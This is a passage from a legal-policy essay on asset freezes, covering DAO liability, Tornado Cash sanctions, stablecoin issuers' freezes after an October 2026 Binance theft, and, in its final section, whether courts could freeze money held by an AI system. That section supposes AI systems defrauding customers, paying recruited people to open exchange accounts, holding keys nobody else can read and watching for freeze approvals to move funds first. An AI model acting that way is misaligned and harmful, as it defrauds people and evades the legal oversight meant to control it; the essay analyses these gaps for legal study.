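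This approach is narrower than Orrick's, which included everyone who held a token. Samuels claimed only that holders who could meaningfully take part in running the business were partners. Chhabria accepted this theory for now but said that later evidence might support a smaller partnership limited to the founders, or a larger one that included every voter or holder. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that the larger version could make someone who bought tokens on an exchange liable for almost unlimited debts from before the purchase. The ruling is also preliminary because Chhabria had to assume that Samuels's allegations were true.

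Partners of this kind are much more useful to a claimant than a chat box, because they have names, offices and bank accounts, and a judge can punish them for disobeying an order. But under *Grupo Mexicano*, the claimant's ability to sue them for damages does not by itself justify a freeze.

### When finding the people is not enough

Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) argues that there are always people involved in a technology, and that the authorities can pursue them even if OFAC cannot sanction the technology itself. American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov with money laundering and sanctions offences six days after Pitman's 2023 ruling. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the other charges. Prosecutors in such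 cases do not have to show that the code is anyone's property.

A conviction punishes past conduct, but it cannot make developers close a pool they no longer control. Tornado Cash had developers and voters, and the Fifth Circuit never denied that they formed an organisation. OFAC lost because it could not show that they owned the pools. In *Ooki DAO*, by contrast, the token holders had the keys, but the CFTC could identify only two of them, and the founders' lawyer said that neither could still vote.

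To stop money from moving, an authority therefore needs either people it can reach who control the money or a firm that can refuse to move it. BCLP suggests that a DAO that earns fees from smart contracts it can change might count as a person with an interest in property. OFAC could then try to list the DAO and block those contracts, if it could also show the foreign interest that IEEPA requires. The DAO's voters would break the law if they used their keys to help it evade the block, but OFAC would still have to identify them.

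## Freezes by token issuers and the Binance theft of October 2026

OFAC failed to keep Tornado Cash's pools on its list because nobody could control them. Issuers of dollar stablecoins, by contrast, can disable their tokens after selling them, even in a self-custody wallet. The two largest issuers are Tether, which issues USDT, and Circle, which issues USDC. Those two tokens make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation (Weeks and Kharif, 2026, *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*). On 29 October 2026 both companies froze tokens within an hour of a theft of more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange.

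### How an issuer disables a token

A stablecoin's smart contract records how many tokens each address holds. When someone tries to send tokens, the contract checks the signature, the balance and whether the address is on a blacklist. If the address is on the blacklist, the contract rejects the transfer. Only the issuer has the keys needed to change the blacklist. The holder of a blacklisted address still has the wallet's secret key and can move any ether in it, but can't move the stablecoins.

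Circle's contract stops a blacklisted address from sending or receiving USDC, while Tether's contract on Ethereum stops it only from sending Tether's token. Tether can also destroy the tokens at a blacklisted address and issue the same number to someone else, which is closer to forfeiture than to a freeze.

The issuing company decides whether to freeze tokens. Staff receive a list of addresses from a court, the police, a sanctions authority or a victim, and check it before the people who hold the keys approve the freeze. Requiring several approvals protects the company against a rogue employee or a stolen key, but it takes time. If the approvals appear on the blockchain one by one, the target may see the first and move the tokens before the last. The company must also repeat the freeze on each blockchain where the target has tokens, and whenever the target moves them to a new address.

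Company policy can cause a longer delay than any of these steps. Weeks and Kharif report that until recently Circle froze tokens only after receiving a court order, and by then they might be gone. Tether was more willing to act without an order, but critics complained that it let some suspect tokens go and held others indefinitely.

### The GENIUS Act and the issuer's own discretion

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, is the first US federal statute written for stablecoins. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. Under the Act, an issuer may operate only if it has the technical ability to obey any "lawful order" to seize, freeze, destroy or block its tokens, and obeys such orders. The order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency, acting under federal law. It must specify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity and be open to review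 or appeal.

Such an order does not have to name the holder, so a wallet's address should usually be enough. The Act also requires issuers to have procedures for blocking transactions that break the law. The Treasury must try to coordinate with issuers before it blocks a foreigner's property, but it need not warn them. Tether has its headquarters in El Salvador, but American exchanges may not offer a foreign issuer's token unless that issuer also can and will obey lawful orders.

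These duties begin when an order arrives. The Act sets no time limit on a freeze that an issuer imposes on its own initiative, and gives the holder no special procedure for contesting one. Issuers base such freezes mainly on their terms of service, which reserve a right to block addresses. This basis is awkward when the holder bought the tokens from an exchange or accepted them as payment, and may never have dealt with the issuer.

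Sanctions law can supply another basis for a freeze. American companies must block property in which the North Korean government has an interest. But on the night of the Binance theft, nobody had publicly established who the thieves were.

A bank has a narrower power over its customer's money. It owes the customer the account balance and must normally follow the customer's instructions, so it needs a legal or contractual ground for refusing to pay. American account agreements commonly let a bank restrict an account when it suspects fraud. In Britain, rules in force since October 2024 let a bank delay an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the instruction, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster is behind the payment. The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it.

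A bank can also close an account. American account agreements often allow this with little or no notice. British providers must normally give 90 days' notice and reasons for accounts opened since late April 2026, with exceptions for suspected crime. The bank must usually pay out the balance when it closes an account, so closure alone does little to stop someone from moving money. A token issuer, by contrast, can keep the value frozen for as long as it likes, even if the holder was never its customer.

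### The night of 29 October

The thieves emptied Binance wallets on ten blockchains. In *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026), TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency for governments and companies, valued the stolen assets at about $6.36 billion. Most of the money left within about 20 minutes, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the $6.3 bil. hack on Binance* (2026).

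The first known warning to an issuer came from outside Binance. Taylor Monahan, a researcher with the security group SEAL, suspected a theft and contacted Tether at 4:38 p.m. New York time, according to *Inside the hour that froze $2.3 billion* (Chowdhary, 2026). The table lists Chowdhary's events in Universal Time, four hours ahead of New York, and adds TRM's record of the freezes, as reported by Novaknown.

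| Universal Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | The main transfers out of Binance begin |
| About 20:25 | Most of the stolen money has left |
| 20:38 | Monahan warns Tether |
| 21:01 | Tether freezes 971.1 million USDT in the main receiving wallet |
| 21:04 | Circle freezes 823 million USDC |
| 21:15 | Binance says publicly that it is investigating a potential security issue |
| 21:18 | Circle's chief executive announces that the company has frozen more than $800 million |
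| About 21:25 | Tether's chief executive announces that the company has frozen more than $1.5 billion |
| 22:01 | Ripple freezes 40.5 million of its dollar token, RLUSD |
| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto venture, freezes 27.8 million of its dollar token, USD1 |
| 00:08, 30 October | A committee that oversees the Arbitrum network takes about $30 million from a thief's wallet |

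Weeks and Kharif report that, in addition to Monahan's warning, the issuers received requests to act from Binance and the US government. Government officials later took much of the credit. In the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), a Secret Service official describes investigators identifying and freezing stolen funds within minutes. The government's requests may well have mattered, but the issuers were the ones that could disable the tokens, and the department did not announce court authority over the money until two weeks later.

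### What got away, and at what price

The thieves knew that issuers could disable stablecoins, so they tried to get rid of theirs. Novaknown reports that they sold about 325 million USDT for roughly 122,300 ether, paying about $2,650 for each ether, more than 10% above the market price of $2,300 to $2,350. Bitquery, another firm that analyses blockchain data, estimated that bad prices cost them about $119 million in total. Most of that went to trading bots, the operators who process Ethereum transactions, and others on the other side of the trades.

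The thieves also used lending platforms, which pool their customers' tokens. One wallet deposited 60 million USDT as collateral on Aave and borrowed about 19,760 ether. A borrower who never intends to repay the loan has in effect sold the collateral. The thieves put another 300 million USDT into JustLend, a similar platform. Tether could not have disabled the pool's address without trapping everyone else's money in it. The Hong Kong court faced a similar problem with Binance's shared wallet.

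These three sums come to 685 million USDT. Tether froze about 1.77 billion, roughly 72% of the combined total. The rest escaped, which shows that once a thief starts trading, an issuer can be too late even if it acts within half an hour of a warning.

The kind of asset mattered more than the speed of the response. Thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, nearly all of it in ether. Weeks later, companies had frozen about $43 million, or 3%. The Binance thieves took far more stablecoins, so the issuers could freeze far more of the money.

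### Why the totals differ

By Binance's count of 3 November, companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion affected, or 45%. Other counts range from about 42% to 47%.

| Who made the count | When | Stolen or affected | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | 00:30 on 30 October | $6.36 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Binance | Later on 30 October | $6.34 billion | About $3 billion |
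| Binance | 3 November | $6.34 billion | $2.85 billion |
| Elliptic | By 5 November | $6.43 billion | About $2.8 billion |
| US Department of Justice | 23 November | More than $6 billion | More than $2.9 billion, including assets seized or returned |

Estimates of the amount stolen vary partly because prices changed. EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) reports that TRM valued the same transfers at $6.36 billion when they took place and at $6.23 billion when it reported them. The thieves took dollar tokens, whose price barely moves, but also ether, XRP and other currencies whose prices were changing.

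The frozen totals also depend on when someone counted and what they included. Binance had reported only $2.54 billion at 23:35 on the night of the theft, before the Arbitrum committee acted. The $2.3 billion in early headlines covers just the first announcements by Tether and Circle. Binance's "frozen or intercepted" covers more than "frozen", and the Justice Department's total covers more still. The figure for Circle alone is about $825 million in TRM's early count and $1.1 billion in Weeks and Kharif.

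Adding these figures together would be a mistake because a token that Circle froze on 29 October may appear again in a court order in November and in a government total later that month. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) warns of this overlap and concludes that nobody can yet tell how much Binance will recover.

### The Arbitrum committee, and the coins nobody could stop

Arbitrum is a network that runs on top of Ethereum to make transactions cheaper. Its Security Council is an elected committee that can change the network's software in an emergency. Four hours after the theft began, the council moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens out of a thief's wallet, which was closer to a seizure than a freeze. The thief had signed nothing, and Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) emphasizes that the council acted without the private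 key.

The sum was about 1% of the money frozen that night, but the freeze shows that the network can matter as much as the currency. A committee could override Arbitrum's ordinary rules to freeze the thieves' ether there, but no committee had that power over the ether they held on Ethereum itself.

On Ethereum and Bitcoin, thousands of independent computers accept any transaction that carries a valid signature. To stop a thief who has the key, the people who run those computers would have to agree to new rules. Ethereum's users did this once, in 2016, after someone drained about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO. The change took about a month and worked only because the fund's code kept the thief from withdrawing the money in the meantime. Some users rejected the new rules and kept using the old version, which still exists as a separate currency.

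Ripple could freeze RLUSD, the dollar token it issues, but not XRP, the older currency associated with the company. The thieves took about $296 million of XRP in the first four minutes, and it was still at one of their addresses at the end of October.

### The five delays

Tether made its first freeze 56 minutes after the main transfers began. Detection, measured up to Monahan's warning, took 33 minutes. Gathering evidence, deciding, delivering the request and complying took the other 23. In Stephen Wilden's case, 50 days passed between the discovery of the fraud and the judge's order.

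Several things made the later stages unusually short. The evidence was on public blockchains, where anyone could see billions of dollars leave Binance's wallets. The issuers needed only the addresses, not the thieves' identities. Binance could also confirm that it had not authorised the transfers, and few victims are as easy to reach or as readily believed. Delivery meant contacting a company, and that company both decided on the freeze and carried it out, so no court had to send an order to a custodian.

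Issuers could still freeze the stolen stablecoins after they left Binance, so what mattered was how long the thieves needed to exchange them for assets without an issuer. Hundreds of millions of dollars' worth is hard to sell quickly at a good price. The simple formula of one minus delay over departure time therefore fails for stablecoins. Most of the money had left Binance in about 20 minutes, so the formula implies that a freeze delayed by 56 minutes would have caught nothing. The formula was right for the bitcoin and ether taken directly from Binance, because no freeze after the first transfer could have caught them in the thieves' own wallets.

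The longest delay was in detecting the theft, as in the invented example of a 48-hour theft. No judge took part that night, so a faster court would have made no difference. An automatic alarm that reached both issuers at 20:10 might have saved more than any change in the law, if the issuers had been willing to trust it.

### What the courts added

The first announced court action in the United States came two weeks after the theft. Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, reported on 12 November that the Justice Department had obtained a court's permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. Companies could then no longer release those assets whenever they chose, and any assets that agents seized moved into official custody. The court's permission did not stop any new transfers, because the companies had already frozen this money as part of a $2.7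 billion total.

On 18 November, Reuters reported that Binance had obtained orders from the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, the financial zone where it has its global hub. The zone has its own legal system, based on English law. *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* (Malinga, 2026) describes a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion against the unidentified people alleged to have carried out the theft. Justice William Stone also granted proprietary injunctions over the stolen assets and ordered some of the unidentified defendants to hand assets over.

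The worldwide order probably added little against the thieves themselves. The FBI and Binance blame TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group whose members have no obvious reason to fear contempt proceedings in Abu Dhabi. North Korea's mission to the United Nations has denied involvement.

The proprietary injunction was more useful because it named companies that held some of the tokens. CoinLab, citing Reuters, reports that the injunction required Circle, World Liberty Financial and 16 other companies to keep the tokens frozen, and forbade them to lend or swap the tokens or mix them with other assets. The court did not accuse any of the 18 companies of wrongdoing. The order turned a voluntary freeze into a legal duty, at least as far as the court could enforce it. It was also a step towards returning the money, because some issuers and exchanges had told Binance they wanted a court order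 before releasing anything.

The injunction did not cover Tether, even though Tether had frozen more than anyone else. Tether said it would work directly with Binance, in consultation with the authorities, to reissue the tokens. The largest share of the frozen money may therefore go back to Binance by agreement between the two companies, with Tether destroying the frozen tokens and creating new ones.

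The Abu Dhabi orders also provide for a list of 26,000 wallet addresses that investigators have linked to the stolen assets. Binance's lawyers update the list and send it to exchanges and issuers. This is faster because Binance need not return to court each time the thieves use a new address. It also gives investigators a great deal of power over people whose cases no judge has considered individually. The risk of error grows as the laundering becomes more elaborate. Greig cites Elliptic's finding that the launderers were creating worthless tokens and trading them through shared pools, so that no money passed directly from the old wallets to the new ones.

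On 23 November the US Department of Justice announced a forfeiture action over more than $1.1 billion. It covered assets that the government had already restrained, so it did not increase the frozen total either. But if the action succeeds, the government will own them. The department presented the case as part of its effort to help Binance recover its losses. The action came 25 days after the theft, which is quick for a case of this size, largely because the companies had kept the money frozen in the meantime.

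The Abu Dhabi court set a hearing for 1 December to decide whether to continue its proprietary injunction and on what terms. Thompson (2026) reports in *Binance’s Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* that by 2 December Binance had also sent notices of the court's orders through bitcoin transactions, in English, Korean and Chinese. Greig quotes the researcher Michael Barnhart as saying that TraderTraitor usually passes stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers, which fits the choice of languages.

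The wallets that received the notices held about 21,543 bitcoin, 85% of it in 19 wallets. Thompson values the total at roughly $1.6 billion, which matches the price of bitcoin in early November. At the early December price of about $59,000, the bitcoin was worth about $1.28 billion.

The notices did not freeze any bitcoin, but they may still matter when the thieves try to sell. A buyer who ignores the warning will find it harder to claim later that they bought in good faith, and an exchange that receives the coins will have less excuse for releasing them.

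### The case against private freezes

The issuers responded quickly because they left out the protections that slow down other freezes. No judge considered the evidence, no rule required the issuers to end the freeze by a certain date, and holders had no right to a hearing. Every official freeze described so far has at least one of these protections on paper, even if it works badly. For example, someone on OFAC's list can go to court.

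Innocent people can lose access to their money as a result. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, points out that hackers did not own all the wallets the issuers targeted, and warns that tainted funds could lead to a freeze on someone else's address. Some of the traders who bought the thieves' USDT may have guessed why a stranger was paying 10% too much for ether, but many such trades pass through automated systems that match buyers with sellers. Freezing every token the thieves had spent would punish people who had given full value, but if Tether froze none of them, thieves could reliably escape a freeze by selling quickly.

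Getting tokens back can be slow and expensive. Customers told Weeks and Kharif that Tether sometimes charges a fee to return frozen tokens. A small holder, like the owner of a seized car, may find that challenging a freeze isn't worth the cost.

The issuers have answered such objections in two ways. Circle's old policy of waiting for a court order left the decision to a judge, but it often meant acting too late. Tether took a similar position in August 2022, when it declined to freeze Tornado Cash addresses without instructions from law enforcement. It argued that freezing on its own initiative could be reckless and might disrupt investigations. On that view, an issuer should carry out public authorities' decisions, and the authorities should answer for mistakes.

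The other answer is that an issuer can reverse a freeze in minutes by removing the address from its blacklist, while a completed theft often can't be reversed. For example, the issuer cannot recover USDT that a thief has already turned into bitcoin. The Binance theft strongly supports this argument, because waiting even a day for a court could have let the thieves sell far more. But it was an easy case because the victim was famous, the transfers were enormous and obvious, and Binance itself asked for the freeze. A business partner who falsely reports a theft to gain an advantage in a contract dispute would give an issuer much weaker evidence and the same pressure to act quickly.

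Reversibility also depends on someone reviewing the freeze. A deadline would require that review without delaying the initial freeze. The issuer could freeze tokens at once but would have to release them unless a court or an authorised agency took over within a fixed time. American prosecutors had court authority over more than $1.2 billion within 14 days of the Binance theft, and the Abu Dhabi orders were public within 20 days. A 30-day limit would have left time for both. It would have put more pressure on Tether, whose frozen tokens were outside the Abu Dhabi injunction, to show which court or agency backed its freeze.

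## Which tools could reach an AI system that is not a legal person

After the Binance theft, Tether and Circle froze stolen tokens before anyone had publicly identified the thieves. The companies needed only wallet addresses, so this kind of freeze might also work on tokens held by an AI system, which has no legal identity. No court is known to have ruled on a freeze of money that an AI system controlled on its own, so lawyers have to reason from the rules for people, companies, ships and software.

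### The legal status of AI systems

Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system in England and Wales. AI has no legal personality there, so a claimant or prosecutor must find a person or company to hold responsible, according to a discussion paper by the Law Commission (2025), the official law reform body. *How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) explains that American law also treats robots as property that cannot be sued. The European Parliament raised the idea of a special legal status for robots in 2017, but the EU has not taken it further.

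Legal personality is a bundle of rights and duties that a legal system chooses to grant. The Law Commission points out that temples in India and a river in New Zealand have a form of it. A legislature could therefore grant it to software, but the American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have barred AI from legal personhood. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) also lists Tennessee and counts similar bills in 12 states.

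Tennessee's bill excludes AI from the state's definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". The senate passed it by 26 to 6 and the house by 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). It is unclear exactly when the bill became law, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending in late June.

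Some of the newer bills would also stop AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office. The Missouri Senate's *SB 859* defines the owner of an AI system as any person or company that creates, controls, deploys, operates or otherwise exercises authority over it. This broad definition would help a claimant find someone to sue, but it might also make a developer the "owner" of an agent it did not know existed.

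The four state laws that rule out legal personality for AI systems change little for asset freezes, because AI systems had no legal personality before. Their main effect, as AI Frontiers explains, is to stop judges from recognising it in future. They do not address whether an AI system may run a company, which is a legal person.

### Companies run by software

In the 2014 essay *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern argued that bitcoin lets software do business on its own account, with no bank or person behind it. Bayern suggested giving such software a limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company whose founders can write its internal rules almost as they like.

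*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out a four-step method for putting a company under a program's control. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder then adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to act as a particular program determines, transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property the program needs, and withdraws. The company now has no members, and its operating agreement gives legal effect to the program's decisions. The program is still not a legal person, but the company is, so the company can own money, sign contracts and appear in court.

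Matt Scherer, a lawyer, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that he thinks courts would not allow the last step. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so on his reading a company without members stops being an LLC. Bayern answers that a definition cannot override a statute's operative provisions. New York's dissolution rules let an LLC survive the loss of its last member in some situations, and Virginia's statute mentions LLCs that start with no members.

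The disagreement matters less because a founder can get nearly the same result in other ways. The founder can create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other and then leave both. Or the founder can pay 1,000 scattered strangers to become members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 to vote against everything. A dishonest founder can invent a member. Bayern also argues that one permissive state would be enough, since other states leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that created it. Bayern, Burri and colleagues examined similar arrangements under German, Swiss and British company law.

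LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that software can be put in control of a company and finds this alarming. The company would give the software an identity that hides the fact that it is software, and most American states will create a company without finding out who controls it. If one state or country tightened its rules, the company could move to another. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, because the software controlling them is hard to catch and impossible to punish.

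A company makes it easier to freeze money, though, because it has a name that a judge can put in an order and a bank can match to an account. If the company ignores a lawsuit, the claimant can win by default, so Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer to defend it.

A chain of companies with no members could still make sanctions harder to enforce. OFAC's block on a listed person automatically covers any company that person owns at least half of. A company with no members has no owners, so the block would probably not pass from one memberless company to the next, and OFAC would have to find and list each of them.

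Arbel (2026) proposes a version that would be easier to police, in which AI systems run a company that humans own. The company would hold the money and computing power its AI systems need, and each system's acts would be traceable to a human owner. But an AI system trying to avoid the law would have no reason to use such a company.

### What AI agents can do with money in 2026

Most wallets sold for AI agents are run by a company or held by a customer. Coinbase, the American exchange, launched Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026, and PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reports that they let agents spend, earn and trade. The agent requests transactions but never sees the secret key, which stays in Coinbase's systems, according to Base's developer guide *Wallet setup*. In Circle's rival product, described in its *Agent wallets*, users keep custody and can set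 daily or monthly spending limits and block particular addresses.

In June Coinbase also began to let customers connect an AI assistant to their ordinary accounts (Riley, *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*, 2026). Coinbase says that users of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude need to log in only once. In November the exchange gave customers more control over how their agents trade (PYMNTS, *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades*, 2026).

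The sums AI agents pay are still small. The best-known payment system for agents is x402, which lets a program pay for a web service when requesting it. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's volume at about $15 million over 109.6 million payments between May 2025 and 21 April 2026, excluding test and sham transactions. That is roughly 14 cents a payment, although Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent.

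Even these figures may overstate demand. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a record of a June meeting of specialists, notes that x402 payments had fallen considerably and that incentives may have prompted some of the early ones. OpenAI had also withdrawn a trial of instant purchases through its chatbot.

Participants at the meeting said that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. Visa lists four parties who might be held responsible for a bad payment: the user, the platform that ran the agent, the developer of the model and the merchant. The money can be frozen before responsibility is settled, provided that some firm can refuse to move it.

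### An AI system that directs a company's bank account

Suppose a company lets an AI system make its payments, and the system starts defrauding customers and sending their money abroad. The company owns the account and the bank controls it, so every tool that works against an ordinary company should work here. A prosecutor can seek a seizure warrant for the balance, and a financial intelligence unit can hold a payment on suspicion alone. A defrauded customer can ask an English judge for a freezing injunction against the company and, if the judge grants it, send the order to the bank. The SEC, CFTC or FTC can ask a federal judge for a freeze if the company's business falls within that agency's field.

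The AI system may keep sending payment instructions after the freeze, but the bank will refuse them. Nobody needs to serve the system with legal papers, persuade it to comply or even know that it exists.

Sanctions are the exception, because OFAC must find a foreign interest in the company's property. OFAC normally could not freeze the property of a company that Americans own and run for their own benefit. A foreign owner would satisfy the requirement, but OFAC would also need a sanctions programme whose criteria fit what the company had done.

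A director who notices the fraud in this case can cancel the system's access to the account within minutes, faster than any legal remedy. In a memberless company, nobody inside could do this, and the bank would be the only barrier. American banks generally have to identify someone who manages a company before opening its account, so the founder would probably have to name a person, whether truthfully or not.

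### An exchange account in a recruited person's name

An AI system that cannot open an exchange account could pay someone to open one and hand over the password. Criminals already recruit people this way to launder money. The exchange would have the recruit's identity documents, and it might not find it suspicious that a program was operating the account, because exchanges now invite customers to connect AI agents.

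The exchange can stop withdrawals, so an authority can again act through the custodian. American prosecutors can name the assets in the account. British investigators can use a crypto wallet freezing order if the exchange has the necessary connection to the United Kingdom. A private claimant can sue the recruit, or "persons unknown" if the exchange has not yet revealed the recruit's name, and serve the injunction on the exchange. A court could also order the recruit to disclose who made contact and how the payment arrived.

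Forfeiture may be easier here than in an ordinary case because nobody can credibly contest it. The AI system can't file a sworn claim to the money. American forfeiture law does not treat a nominee with no real control over the property as an owner, so an innocent-owner defence would probably fail for a recruit who handed over the password. If nobody files a claim, an agency can forfeit all but the largest sums without going to court.

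The freeze could fail if the recruit opened the account at an exchange that ignores foreign courts, as HTX did when Stephen Wilden's lawyers wrote to it. It could also fail if the AI system has hundreds of recruits, because an order that names one recruit's account would not cover the others' accounts. The Abu Dhabi orders in the Binance case dealt with a similar problem by letting lawyers keep adding addresses to a list.

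### Bitcoin that only an AI system can move

A program needs only a secret key to hold bitcoin, and the key is a very large random number that any computer can generate. Suppose an AI system has created a key, stored it where nobody else can read it and received bitcoin at the matching address. No custodian holds this bitcoin, and bitcoin has no issuer.

An American court could still hear a forfeiture case against the bitcoin. Federal law allows such a case wherever part of the offence took place, even if the property is abroad, and the government could identify the bitcoin by its address. But even if the government won, the AI system could go on spending the bitcoin. The judgment would be useful only if the coins reached an exchange or a buyer that an American court could punish, and even then a good-faith buyer could keep them.

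The other tools have the same weakness. If OFAC could link the address to someone, it could publish the address, and exchanges would then refuse the coins. An English injunction against persons unknown would bind an exchange that had notice of it and was within the court's reach. A stablecoin issuer could act only after the system exchanged its bitcoin for stablecoins. Even then, a program that constantly monitored the blockchain might detect the first approval of a freeze and move the stablecoins before the freeze took effect.

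But the AI system has to run on a computer, which may be easier to find than a person who knows a key. One participant at the Clifford Chance meeting thought disputes about an agent's identity would ultimately depend on who owns the hardware. Officers with a search warrant might be able to copy the key from a rented server and move the bitcoin into official custody. British officers can already do this if they find a device that contains a key.

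A judge might also order the hosting company to switch the program off, as the judge in the Ooki DAO case ordered web hosts to remove the DAO's pages. No court is known to have used such an order to freeze cryptocurrency. Switching the program off would freeze the money only if no other copy of the program had the key. If the key existed nowhere else, switching off the computer could put the money permanently beyond the victims' reach, so investigators would need to copy the machine's contents first. That may fail too, because some processors encrypt a program's memory so that the machine's owner can't read it.

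The table compares the tools, treating the bank account and the exchange account together. Its times don't include detecting the problem or tracing the money, which usually take the longest.

| Tool | Speed | Evidence needed at the start | What it can name | Bank or exchange account | Bitcoin only the AI can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture | About two weeks to court authority in the Binance case; months or years to final ownership | Probable cause to link the asset to an offence | The asset | Yes | Only if officials get the key |
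| Sanctions | At once when signed, often after months of preparation | A reasonable basis for the accusation | A person or organisation, or an asset in which one has an interest | Yes, with a foreign interest | No, but exchanges may refuse the coins |
| Regulators' court orders | One or two days in the DEBT Box and My Forex Funds cases | Varies, but usually a likely breach of the agency's rules | A person, company or association | Yes, within the agency's field | No |
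| Intelligence units' holds | Possibly within hours | Suspicion | A transaction or account | Yes, for days or weeks | No |
| Private injunctions | Hours to days after the application | In England, a good arguable case and a real risk of dissipation | A named or described person | Yes, if the custodian obeys the court | No, but they can bind an exchange that receives the coins |
| Issuer freezes | Under an hour at best | Whatever the issuer accepts | A wallet address | Rarely, because customers share the exchange's wallets | No |

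### Whether an AI system's act can be the offence

Civil forfeiture requires an offence but not a conviction, and in *The Palmyra* human pirates had plainly committed an offence. Most federal criminal statutes begin with "whoever". The US Code's general definitions extend that word to individuals, companies and associations, but do not mention programs. A court would therefore probably hold that an AI system cannot commit wire fraud, even if its conduct closely resembles it.

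If a person deliberately set the system to steal, that person committed the crime and the system was the tool. The case is harder when nobody intended the theft. The Law Commission gives the example of a company whose AI system writes to investors and learns that false statements sell more, while nobody reads the messages. Under British law the company commits an offence only if people in it knew of a false statement or were reckless about one, so the investors may have lost their money without any crime.

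British account freezing orders raise the same problem, since they require "unlawful conduct", which means conduct that breaks the criminal law. But the problem probably matters less when the assets are frozen than at trial. When millions of dollars vanish from an exchange, investigators have good reason to suspect a human thief, and they need only reasonable suspicion or probable cause to freeze the money. It might stay frozen for months before they learn that no human was to blame. The government could then lose the forfeiture case and have to release the money.

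Victims may be in a stronger position than the state. Someone whose bitcoin leaves a wallet without permission can claim that they still own it, regardless of the taker's state of mind. An English claim to recover money paid by mistake also doesn't require the recipient to have been dishonest. Both claims could support a proprietary injunction if there is someone to sue. A claim for deceit, however, would need a person who knew that a statement was false.

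### Property with no legal owner

The Fifth Circuit held that OFAC could not sanction Tornado Cash's unchangeable pools because they were not capable of being owned. Bitcoin that an AI system controls should pass that test, because it can still be owned while a program holds the key. Anyone with the key can use the bitcoin and exclude everyone else, and courts in England, Singapore and Hong Kong have treated cryptocurrency as property.

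The requirement of a foreign interest is harder to meet, because the AI system can't have an interest of its own, though someone else may have one. If the bitcoin is stolen, the victim probably still owns it. If the system earned it, the most likely owner is whoever deployed the system, since the law generally treats a program as its user's tool. Ownerless money may therefore be rare. It could arise, for instance, if the person who deployed the system had deliberately abandoned all claim to its earnings.

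IEEPA does not require that the foreigner with an interest in the property has done anything wrong. The 1940 freeze on Danish and Norwegian property protected the owners. By the same logic, a president might be able to block bitcoin that an AI system had taken from a foreign victim, based on the victim's interest in it. This would need a new order, because existing sanctions orders mostly cover the property of people who meet their criteria for listing. No court has considered the argument.

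### Who answers the claim, and who fears contempt

A claimant could describe the defendants as the people who control or deployed the software behind a wallet. If such people exist and are likely to see a message sent to the wallet, an English court could probably proceed against them. If no human controls the wallet, the message reaches only a program, and *Cameron*, the hit-and-run case, suggests that the claim should stop because nobody has had a chance to be heard.

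The claimant might have a better chance of success with an order describing people who have not yet done anything, such as anyone who later receives the coins. This would be a considerable extension of the *Wolverhampton* ruling, from land to cryptocurrency, but it would direct the order at people who can read and obey it.

Contempt of court depends on a fear of punishment. LoPucki argues that software lacks this fear, since it can copy itself and has no body to lock up. AI Frontiers is less certain, because an AI system with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them, and the threat of losing either might influence it even if it felt nothing. That may be right, but it doesn't help with a freeze, because a court can take the system's money only if it can reach it, and in that case the court could freeze the money without using the threat.

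Courts already freeze the assets of defendants who have no fear of contempt, such as North Korean hackers, whom an English court cannot realistically imprison. It cannot imprison an AI system either, but freezing orders work through banks and exchanges, which have the same reason to obey in both cases.

### Money earned lawfully

Suppose an AI system earned its bitcoin by writing software for customers, not by theft, and officials fear what it will do with the money. Forfeiture generally does not apply, because no offence gives the state a claim to the bitcoin, and there is no victim to ask for a proprietary injunction.

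Sanctions and ordinary freezing injunctions can reach money unconnected to any wrongdoing, but they require a person who meets the sanctions criteria or owes the claimant something, and the AI system is not a legal person. Tools that can target an asset without naming its owner mostly require the asset to be tainted by wrongdoing. Most of these tools therefore can't reach untainted money held by an AI system with no person behind it.

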